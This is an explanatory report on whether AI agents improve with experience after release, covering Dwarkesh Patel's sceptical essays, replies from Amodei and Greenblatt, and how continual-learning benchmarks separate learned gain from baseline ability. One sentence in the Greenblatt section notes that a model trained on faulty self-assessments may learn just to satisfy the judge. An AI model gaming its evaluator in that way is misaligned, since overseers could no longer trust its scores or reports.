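# Tests of whether AI agents learn on the job, and forecasts of when they will

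## The claim that AI agents do not learn on the job

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks by using tools over many steps. It might search a company's files, write and run code, or fill in forms on a website. Learning on the job means getting better at a particular job after the model's release, through the experience and feedback of doing it. People do this routinely, but whether agents do is disputed, and the answer affects how soon they could take over whole jobs rather than single tasks. Researchers call this ability continual learning, which means improving through a sequence of experiences without losing what was learned earlier.

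Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on which AI researchers often appear, published the best-known statement of the sceptical view, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, on 2 June 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Patel thought the models of the day were impressive but complained that they did not improve with use.

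### What stays fixed after release and what can change

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, each of which controls how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model's outputs are useful. Developers then freeze the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so praising or correcting an answer does not change them. One good reason for the freeze is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting and have known about for more than 35 years. Another is that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every remark.

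Developers can still change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, a popular and inexpensive variety, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Either way, somebody has to assemble the examples and run the training, so fine-tuning as companies usually practise it is very different from an employee picking things up over a week.

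Anything else an agent acquires after release has to pass through its context window, the material a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro can hold about two million tokens, which Transformer equates to about 25 novels. Models do improve within the window, through what is called in-context learning. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) describes this as a network's ability to carry out new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

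In-context learning is quick but uses a lot of memory. Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calculates how much for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each token in the context window adds 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory. Training, by contrast, compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. In-context learning therefore takes roughly 35 million times as much space per token. These figures measure storage, not knowledge, but they explain why nobody simply lets the window grow for years.

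Long jobs therefore overrun the window, and developers work around this in two ways. Compaction replaces a long working history with a summary so the agent can continue. Notes are text that an agent saves outside the window and can read later. The memory feature of a chat product works similarly, storing facts about the user in a separate database. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, notes and working loop. None of this changes the model's weights, so an agent that reads its saved notes has more information to work from but is still the same model.

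### Patel's argument

Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He wanted models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out passages worth posting as clips, and draft essays with him. These are short, self-contained language tasks, which ought to suit a language model best, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might start no higher but would get better, and Patel found no way to get the same effect by giving a model high-level feedback. Users get the abilities a model has "out of the box", and rewording its standing instructions produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his staff. He argued that people are useful less because of their raw intelligence than because they can build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice.

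Patel's example is learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into one, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher refines the instructions for the student after him. Patel holds that no instructions, however polished, would produce a player this way, and that users have only instructions to teach a model with. The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to describe, and playing a wind instrument is close to an extreme case. But plenty of office knowledge, such as which client wants invoices in which format, fits into a sentence.

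Patel granted that models learn something within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he wrote his own versions and showed them to the model, and its later suggestions were good. But the model lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, did not solve the problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation that it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

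Patel's standard was an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, would understand his preferences, his channel and what works for the audience as well as a human editor would after the same time. He gave even odds of this happening by 2032. His human editors reached that level without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their work. They noticed many small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked. Because AI had no equivalent way of learning, he expected that more than three quarters of white-collar employment would remain if AI progress stopped completely in mid-2025.

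Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an example from biology. A biologist told him that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed that a job contains a hundred such tasks, which change from day to day. Nobody would find it worthwhile, he argued, to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

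### Amodei's reply: reading in place of experience

In February 2026, Patel put the video-editor example to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that AI may be able to do most of what is needed without learning on the job as people do. He said that training on a broad range of material gives a model wider knowledge than any employee has, and in-context learning supplies the specifics. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term", and said a person would need days or weeks to read the million tokens a model can take in at once. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, but he was not certain. Anthropic was also working on continual learning itself, which he thought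 had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

Amodei's evidence came from programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's codebase, whereas a coding agent reads the code into its context window and starts work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not high on the list of complaints he saw about Claude Code, and that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves. He has a commercial interest in the product, and satisfied engineers are weak evidence. Patel reminded him of a study from the previous year in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable.

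Patel's main answer was that code is a special case. A codebase is a written record of knowledge that would otherwise be in people's heads, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase gives the model everything a human would have had to learn, then the context window was sufficient for that job. They can both be right about programming, but they disagree about how much of what other workers learn is written down, or could be. For the video editor's job, Amodei imagined a system that would go through Patel's earlier interviews, the history of his edits and the reactions on Twitter, question him and his staff, and use what it learned to do the job.

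A rough calculation suggests that this could work more easily for language than for video. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Over 125 eight-hour working days, that makes two million words, not far beyond the largest context windows. The words an employee hears and reads in six months would therefore nearly fit, if somebody recorded them. By Patel's figure, an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so an agent that watched footage as a video editor does would fill a million-token window in its first hour.

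Patel told Amodei that users see models perform worse as the context grows. Amodei called this an engineering problem and suggested that a developer may train a model on short contexts and then offer it to customers with long ones. Patel later read that remark as a hint that skill acquired on short tasks does not carry over fully to long ones, though he said he might be making too much of it.

Other writers have defended notes and context as a substitute for changing a model's weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that they suffice for most practical purposes, but acknowledges that it has not tested its own training proposal. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the 2025 essay point by point. He suggested that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, a user could save such examples and load them at the start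 of every session. To prevent the lost optimisation, he wrote, a programmer would explain the reason for it in a code comment, which the agent would see before changing anything. He did not know whether that worked yet. He also observed that companies put enormous effort into training people, who in some jobs take years to justify their pay, and that hardly anyone had put comparable effort into an AI system.

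Patel still held this view in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone story and maintained that agents which can only write files for themselves from one session to the next will not do whole jobs as competently as people. A month later, his podcast ran a paid sponsor message, printed with the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, for an agent that reads the transcript of a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences, suggests edits and sends him its best candidates for clips. Picking clips was one of his original examples, and this agent does it using notes. But an advertisement is poor evidence that the suggestions are good, and it includes no claim that they improve with use.

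### Greenblatt's reply: a gap of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the 2025 essay, including the value of learning on the job. In an objection that Zvi reprinted, he disputed the idea that training cannot resemble human learning. The training in question is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights shifted towards whatever scored well. Patel had imagined a model that turns a user's feedback into practice problems and trains on them, which he thought would be very hard to build. Greenblatt thought the practice problems were unnecessary. He suggested that people at work mostly are told by a colleague, or see from the result, that something went well or badly, and then adjust. He thought one could train an AI on the same signals.

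On this view, current models have two weaknesses, both of which can be improved gradually. They learn too little from each example, which is called low sample efficiency, and they do not judge their own work reliably enough. A model trained on faulty judgments may just learn to satisfy the judge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, described the second weakness in Patel's September 2026 episode, saying that work stalls where models cannot check themselves well enough.

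The distance in sample efficiency is large. Patel sets the 200 million or so words that a person meets before adulthood against the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. That is a factor of at least 50,000, and he puts it at close to a million. He also argues that larger models will not close it. In the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to many training runs, a model's error is

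L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Size and data contribute separate terms. Making N infinite removes the middle term, and the data can then shrink only until the last term has grown to fill the space. With the published constants, that saves a factor of about ten.

This is a strong argument against relying on size, but a weaker one against Greenblatt, who was also counting on better training methods and thought in-context learning was a plausible route. The formula describes learning from scratch, but a trained model may need only a few examples within a session, as Patel's essay-writing showed. By June 2026 Patel was calling sample efficiency and continual learning deeply connected problems, since a single job yields little data. He and Greenblatt now disagree mostly about whether ordinary progress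 will close the gap.

Greenblatt also guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for the podcast tasks, and that the obstacle was that no company sold this as an easy feature. On most other useful work, he argued, agents were limited by their general competence rather than by a failure to learn. In 2025 they could not match a software engineer given three hours, because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. That argument is now dated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, forecasts that by the end of that year AI will succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. As general competence stops being the limit, a failure to learn becomes a more likely explanation for whatever agents still cannot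 do.

### What an observer could check

Some of this disagreement is about what "learning" means. Transformer treats learning as a change in the weights, and by that definition an agent with frozen weights cannot learn. An employer would care about how well the agent does the job. If learning on the job means getting better at the job, then an agent that improves by keeping excellent notes has learned. Observing agents at work could then refute the claim that they do not learn.

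The most direct test is to measure whether an agent improves with repeated work. An agent that learns on the job should, after feedback on fifty similar assignments for the same client, do the later ones better or faster than the early ones, as Patel's editors did.

The macrophage slides call for a different test, of whether the agent can master tools and procedures that its training did not cover. An agent with broad training can do familiar work well even if it cannot learn. Testing it on a laboratory's own way of preparing slides, or on a program that only one company uses, would show whether it can.

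Learning on the job also requires an agent to keep feedback for weeks and apply it when nobody repeats it. A model that adopts a writer's style by the fifth paragraph has learned something, but the video editor has to know in June what the boss said in January, after many sessions and compactions.

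## How to measure learning separately from ability

A test of learning on the job has to separate what an agent learned during the work from what it could already do. Ordinary benchmarks don't do this. The tester wipes the model's memory between problems and reports the share it solved. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, compared these resets to restarting your life every time you do something.

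Letting the agent keep its memory between problems is a start, but its scores alone still do not show whether it learned. A high average may only mean that the agent was good from the first problem. Rising scores look more convincing, but they may rise only because the later problems are easier. *ContinualSkillBench*, by contrast, orders its 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields from easy to hard, so an agent's scores could stay flat or fall even if it learned steadily.

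### The stateless baseline and gain

To measure how experience affected an agent's performance on the tenth task, the tester needs to know how the same agent would have done without the first nine. The tester therefore runs the whole sequence twice. In the first run, the agent can keep anything from earlier tasks, such as its conversation, notes, files or changed weights. In the second run, called the stateless baseline, the tester wipes all of that before each task.

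Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark of six task sequences on this principle. They call the difference between the two runs gain. For task t it is

gain(t) = score(t) with history − score(t) without history

The comparison uses the same agent and the same task on both sides, so the task's difficulty and the agent's starting ability cancel out. Averaging the differences over all tasks gives the mean gain.

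Mean gain is awkward for comparing agents that start at different levels. If the maximum score is 1, an agent that scores 0.90 without history can gain at most 0.10, while an agent that scores 0.40 can gain 0.60. Normalized gain corrects for this by dividing by the room available:

normalized gain = (mean score with history − mean score without) / (maximum score − mean score without)

The result is the fraction of the possible improvement that the agent achieved through experience. It is zero if the experience did not help and negative if it made performance worse. In education research, Richard Hake used a similar measure in a survey of about six thousand physics students, published in 1998.

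The following numbers are invented. Three agents each do five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The tasks for agents A and B are equally difficult throughout, while those for agent C get steadily easier.

| Agent | Run | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | With history | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | Without | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
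| B | With history | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B | Without | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | With history | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | Without | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Agent A has the highest scores but has learned nothing. Agent B has a mean gain of 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The most it could have gained over its baseline was 0.60, so its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Agent C has zero gain because its scores climb just as steeply when the tester wipes its memory. Its curve is the steepest of the three, so anyone who saw only the runs with history would call it the fastest learner.

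An agent has no history on its first task, so any gain there is due to chance. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of machine-learning research problems and left the first problem in each series out of its averages. Doing the same for agent B would raise its mean gain from 0.15 to about 0.19, so comparisons between benchmarks need to account for whether each one counts the first task.

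Gain does not replace the score, because an employer choosing today would still want agent A. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the same kind. Its agents played chess in rounds and revised their own saved notes and programs between rounds. On games kept out of that process, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from nearly zero to 36.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about as much as Claude Fable 5 but finished about where Claude Fable 5 had started. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost, against 57 for Claude Fable 5. Asawa recommends looking at score, gain and cost together for this reason.

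### What a task must offer

A gain of zero counts against an agent only if there was something to learn. Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for a valid task sequence:

- **Room to improve.** The agent must start well below the maximum, and what it lacks must be particular to the setting, so that a model could not have picked it up in its original training.
- **Hidden structure shared across tasks.** Earlier tasks must contain something that helps with later ones, and the agent has to discover it, because nobody describes it in the instructions.
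- **Informative feedback.** The agent must be able to find out how it is doing, for instance from error messages, failed tests or the results of its predictions.

One test sequence consists of 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table and column names. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of those queries it did not use. The database stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent cannot infer this from general knowledge of databases, but if it discovers it early, it can answer later questions with fewer queries.

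These conditions rule out simply stringing together problems from an existing benchmark. Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition where solving one problem doesn't make the next easier, so even an excellent learner could show no gain. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared "compositional" streams, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with naive streams that don't guarantee such reuse. The compositional streams separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive streams, which did little to distinguish them.

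So an agent's failure to improve over a series of unrelated tasks is weak evidence for Patel's claim that agents do not learn on the job. But success on a compositional stream, where the solution to one task is a component of the next, may overstate how well an agent would learn on the job, because employers don't arrange work that way. The tasks in most real jobs are probably more closely related than those in the first kind of test and less closely related than those in the second.

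Agents may also get too little feedback to learn from. In another of the six sequences in Continual Learning Bench, agents estimate survival rates for a fictional disease from a series of studies, each with its own biases and column names. They receive no score between studies and can learn only by comparing them. Medical experts judged the hidden structure learnable, but the agents learned very little of it. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the data, though the lack of scores may also be part of the explanation.

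Even a good sequence of tasks can reward copying. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. Each puzzle returns several times with a new input, so a saved answer is useless and the agent needs the rule. The agent is penalized for each wrong answer and each worked demonstration it requests. As a control, Lenton and colleagues ran a simple program that stores every demonstration a model has requested and shows it again without a further penalty. The program doesn't try to save the rule, yet it reduced penalties on returning puzzles by 37% with one model and 44% with another. It didn't reduce them on puzzles that were new to the models. A memory system that can't beat this program has therefore achieved little, even if its gain is well above zero.

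### Stability, plasticity and generalization

Jobs change, a process researchers call drift, and some of what an employee has learned goes out of date. Halfway through the database questions, for example, Asawa and colleagues simulate a migration that renames a table, adds a new price column and changes how some dates appear. An agent will get answers wrong if it trusts its old notes completely, and will have to rediscover what is still true if it discards them all.

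Asawa and colleagues split normalized gain into two parts to capture this. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow while conditions hold, when the agent has had some feedback on the new situation. If f is the fraction of tasks that come first in their block, then

stability = f × (mean gain on first tasks) / (maximum score − mean score without history)

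plasticity = (1 − f) × (mean gain on the other tasks) / (maximum score − mean score without history)

and the two add up to the normalized gain.

Suppose agent B's conditions changed between tasks 3 and 4. Tasks 1 and 4 are the first in their blocks, with gains of 0 and 0.25, so stability is 0.4 × 0.125 / 0.60, or about 0.08. The other three tasks have a mean gain of about 0.17, so plasticity is 0.6 × 0.17 / 0.60, or about 0.17. Plasticity is about twice as large, partly because it covers more tasks and partly because task 1 counts towards stability even though the agent had no experience to draw on. The split is useful for comparing two agents on the same sequence, but it is a poor way to judge whether one agent keeps old knowledge better than it acquires new knowledge.

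Other researchers use "plasticity" and "stability" for different quantities. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) uses the classical definitions, in which plasticity is the improvement on the current task and stability is the average change on earlier tasks. After a database migration, this kind of stability would mean that the agent can still answer questions about the old database, whereas stability in Continual Learning Bench would mean that knowing the old database helps with the new one. Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain per dollar spent on learning.

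The definitions in *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, have a more serious problem, because they don't subtract a stateless baseline. Plasticity is the average success rate on each task immediately after the agent has processed it, stability is one minus the average amount forgotten, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. Agent A, which learned nothing and so had nothing to forget, would score 0.80 for plasticity, 1 for stability and 0.89 overall. Agent B would score only 0.71 overall, even if it forgot nothing.

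AgentCL, the benchmark from Shu and colleagues, scores agents on a first pass through a stream of tasks, then on a second pass through the same stream, and finally on held-out tasks. The first pass measures plasticity, meaning whether agents pick up and reuse material as they go. The second pass gives evidence about stability, since an agent that kept what it learned should do at least as well on tasks it has seen before. The held-out tasks test generalization, meaning whether experience helps with new problems.

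The best coding accuracies that Shu and colleagues obtained were 66.7% on the first pass, 64.6% on the second and 71.7% on held-out tasks. The higher held-out score doesn't show that the agents generalized better than they remembered, because the held-out problems come from a different collection and may be easier. The only way to tell is to measure the agents' gain over a memoryless agent on the same problems. Shu and colleagues found that held-out gains were often small and that memory sometimes made results worse.

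A second pass over identical tasks also doesn't show whether the agent remembers a method or just an answer. To distinguish the two, Continual-ARC freezes the agent after the sequence of puzzles and gives it two tests, one with new versions of the puzzles it has seen and one with puzzles it has never seen. Lenton and colleagues call success on the first test memorization and success on the second generalization. An agent that had saved a working program for every puzzle would do very well on the first test but would not improve on the second.

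### A long run of practice against a short one

Instead of wiping an agent's memory before every task, a tester can give some runs of the agent a lot of practice and others very little, then compare their final results. This suits games and other work in which the same task repeats. The research organisation Epoch AI uses long runs in EBR-bench, a benchmark in which agents play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Epoch AI gives an agent 10 or 30 playthroughs and asks it to do as well as it can on the last fifth of them, so two playthroughs count in a run of 10. A matching short run would have only two playthroughs, both of which count, and any difference between the results would be the value of eight practice games.

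This comparison avoids a problem with the score curve within a single run. Epoch AI tells agents that only the final playthroughs count and that they can use the rest to explore, so scores might rise at the end because the agents have stopped experimenting, even if they learned nothing from the experiments. In a short run, agents have no reason to play below their best.

This method gives the tester only one number for the whole run, whereas a stateless baseline gives a gain for every task and so shows when the learning happened. Fast learners also get low learning scores, because an agent that mastered the game in its first playthrough would do almost as well in the short run as in the long one.

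Singh and colleagues get more detail by freezing the agent's saved notes and programs after every round and testing each version on fresh games. In Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last version, when a mistake in building one of its tools made its score drop sharply. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed most of the improvement.

### Order, luck and small denominators

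Task order can change the result. In *LifeMem* (2026), a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.63 when they came in random order. Asawa and colleagues reduce this effect by shuffling tasks within each block, where the design allows it, and averaging over five runs. Lenton and colleagues give every system the same fixed sequence, which treats the systems equally, but their ranking might change with a different sequence.

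Five runs are few, and Asawa and colleagues ran the stateless baseline only once for each system and task. They reasoned that order cannot affect an agent with no memory. But a model's answers also vary by chance, and a lucky or unlucky baseline shifts every gain calculated from it. Their results for individual tasks give the gain the same margin of error as the score, as if the baseline were exact. If single runs with and without memory varied equally, the true margin on the gain would be about two and a half times as wide.

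Qin and colleagues made most comparisons with only one pair of runs. They repeated the pair three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its gain in research efficiency, which measures how early good solutions appear, varied by up to 7.14 points. They consider this variation small compared with the overall effects, and it is small compared with the 21.3 points that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained on average. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 6.1 points and GPT-5.4 only 3.0, and it is hard to be confident about gains of that size with so few repeats.

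Their experiment also shows that the measured benefit of memory depends heavily on when one scores the agents. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory led agents without it by 24.0 points on average. At the deadline, they led by 1.2 points. Experience made the agents faster but hardly improved their final work. To see which part of the experience mattered, Qin and colleagues gave agents notes from relevant earlier tasks, shuffled notes, or no notes. Relevant notes changed the agents' first attempts and how they searched, but did not consistently improve the final results.

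Taking the better of two results can make luck look like improvement. Suppose an agent never learns and is equally likely to score 40 or 60 in each game. Its average is 50, but the better of two games averages 55 because it has a three-in-four chance of scoring 60 at least once. The main score in EBR-bench is the better of the final two playthroughs, so comparing it with the average of earlier playthroughs would make this agent appear to gain five points from learning. The fair comparison is with the better of two early playthroughs, or with a short run scored the same way.

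The gain can also look too large if testers do too little to get the model's best performance in the stateless baseline run, a problem called weak elicitation. Lenton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 31 of 100 unseen puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 when it had to work through an agent scaffold, with its memory wiped in both cases. If the model later learns to handle the scaffold, part of its gain just recovers an ability it already had.

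Normalized gain is least reliable when an agent starts near the maximum score. An agent that scores 0.98 without history and 0.99 with it has a normalized gain of 0.50, twice that of agent B, though its score rose by only 0.01. Lenton and colleagues give a similar warning about costs. Cutting spending from 2% of the budget to 1% saves half, while cutting it from 100% to 90% saves only a tenth. They show the amounts spent alongside the shares saved and publish no single overall score.

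The maximum may also be out of reach. A perfect score on the database questions requires the agent to answer every one without a single exploratory query, including the first, when it has never seen the tables. Even an ideal learner would therefore have a normalized gain below 1. During the main sequence of Continual-ARC, Lenton and colleagues use a more realistic ceiling, which they calculate by assuming that an agent with perfect memory would pay the usual cost the first time it meets a puzzle and nothing when the puzzle returns:

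share learned = (cost without history − cost with history) / (cost without history − cost with perfect memory)

A score of 1 on this scale means that the agent wasted nothing it could have remembered.

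## Learning curves across repeated work in one setting

Earlier attempts to measure whether agents improve with repeated work used software projects, which keep public records of bug reports and accepted fixes. *SWE-Bench-CL* arranged 273 of these reports from eight open-source projects into sequences, sorted by date and difficulty. It produced no usable learning curves. The testing software was meant for an older collection of problems and often failed on this one, so models generally passed fewer than 8.5% of the tasks. Agents with memory did about as well as agents without it, or slightly worse, probably because most of the attempts they could remember had failed. Even a good learner might have found little to reuse, because the tasks had little in common: the average similarity between two fixes was 0.18, on a scale where identical fixes score 1.

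LifelongAgentBench, also from 2025, grouped its tasks by skills its designers named in advance, such as particular database and command-line operations. Asawa and colleagues object that these are general skills, which a well-trained model may already have.

Asawa and other researchers at Berkeley built Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, with the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI. Its six sequences contain 301 tasks: 120 hands of poker, 90 radio scans, 40 database questions, 20 patient studies, 19 software bugs and 12 sales forecasts. Two of the researchers checked each sequence. Two or three specialists then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early tasks was reusable later, and whether an agent could visibly improve in the time available. Each specialist spent about two hours per round of review. They reviewed the designs but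 did not work through the sequences themselves, so their approval does not show how fast a person would learn.

Asawa and colleagues tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models carried their experience from task to task in several ways:

- **Plain history** keeps the full record of earlier tasks in the context window and cuts it only if the window overflows.
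- **A notepad** leaves the model to write and revise its own notes, which it sees at the start of each step.
- **Mem0** is a memory program that extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant to each new step.
- **ACE** maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after every task.
- **Claude Code and Codex** are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Each worked through a sequence in one long conversation, with automatic compaction.

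Testing every model with every method would have cost thousands of dollars more, so there are only 12 combinations.

### Fixing bugs in two codebases

The software bugs are the closest match to an ordinary workplace. The agent receives nine real bug reports from tablib, a Python library for handling tables of data, and then ten from tenacity, a library for retrying operations that fail. For each report it gets a fresh copy of the code from the time of the bug. It explores and edits the code by running commands, then submits a fix, which hidden tests check. A correct fix scores

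score = 1 − (steps used − 1) / 40

and a failed one scores zero. An agent that needs 21 steps therefore scores 0.5.

Bug reports from the same project often concern the same few files. By its fourth bug in tablib, an agent that learns should know where the main code is and how to run the tests, so it can skip most of the exploration. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa said that a coding agent may run 60 commands just to look around at the start of a session, then do the same in the next one. He thought a person would have a rough picture of the code after one or two tasks.

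Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.8 out of 19 with its plain history and 7.1 without it. If the whole gain of 2.7 came from working faster, the agent used about six fewer commands per bug. Some of the gain may instead come from bugs it would otherwise have failed to fix. Asawa and colleagues describe the curves with and without history as overlapping on this sequence, but their totals differ clearly, with a standard error of only 0.2.

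Other systems did less well, and four of the 12 scored lower with experience than without it. Codex and Claude Code are the two products in the comparison that programmers use. Codex was one of the four that scored lower, but it had only one run. Claude Code gained 0.7 with a standard error of 1.8, so it may have learned nothing.

Mem0 with GPT-5.4 had the largest gain, 3.0, partly because it started low. With its memory wiped, GPT-5.4 scored from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the scaffold, and Mem0's baseline was the lowest. That range is wider than most of the gains, and each baseline comes from a single run, so there is no way to tell how much of the range is due to chance.

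The sequence leaves out much of what a new programmer has to learn. No colleague reviews the fix or explains why the code is written as it is. Both projects are also public, so the models may have been trained on the code, in which case they would have less to learn than they would with a company's private code.

### Where experience helped and where it did not

Sales forecasting produced the largest gain. The agent works for a fictional furniture retailer with stores in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each year it sees one store's sales for the past year and must produce 75 forecasts covering different products, stores and future years. The retailer's data warehouse deletes older sales records, but an agent with memory can keep its own copies, along with any code and statistical models it has written. Products fall into groups with steady growth rates, which are much easier to estimate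 from several years of records than from one year at one store. Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts had improved by the third year and stayed good.

In the radio sequence, the agent has to map which channels are in use from 90 scans of a band. Transmitters go silent for long periods, so a single scan shows only some of them. The score is the overlap between the agent's map and the true one. All 12 systems averaged 0.22 without history. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51 with its plain history but stayed at 0.22 with ACE. A perfect score is impossible because the true map includes channels that hardly transmit during the first 30 scans.

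Results were much weaker in poker. The agent plays against three simple computer opponents, each with a fixed weakness. One calls every bet, so the right response is to bet heavily with good cards and never bluff. A player who knew all three strategies would win about 9.5 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Claude Code won the most, at 2.9 per hand, but that was only 0.5 more than it won without experience. Five of the 12 systems won less with experience than without it.

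Agents showed almost no reliable learning from the studies of patients with a fictional disease. Five research programmes each contribute four studies, and after every study the agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients, including groups that the study did not cover. GPT-5.4 with its plain history had the best total score, but it did equally well without history.

This table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history, the system with the highest overall gain. The last column is the normalized gain, calculated from the published totals.

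| Sequence | Mean score without history | Mean score with history | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio scans | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software bugs | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Patient studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.6 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 3% |

The average is 25%, but it would be 16% without the sales forecasts. In forecasting and radio monitoring, an agent does better by keeping records it would otherwise lose. In poker and the patient studies, it has to work out something that no single record contains, such as an opponent's strategy or the bias in a study, which may be why experience helped much less there. Keeping good records is part of many jobs, but Patel's complaint was mainly about the kind of learning that poker and the patient studies require.

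### Plain history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues published the gains below in June 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. The leaderboard column shows the figures on their public leaderboard in late November 2026.

| Method | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
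| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Plain history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% (one run) | 12.0% | $27 |
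| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | 8.1% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 3.6% | $15 |

Every system had a positive average gain, so agents can improve with experience, at least over sequences of this length. But even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

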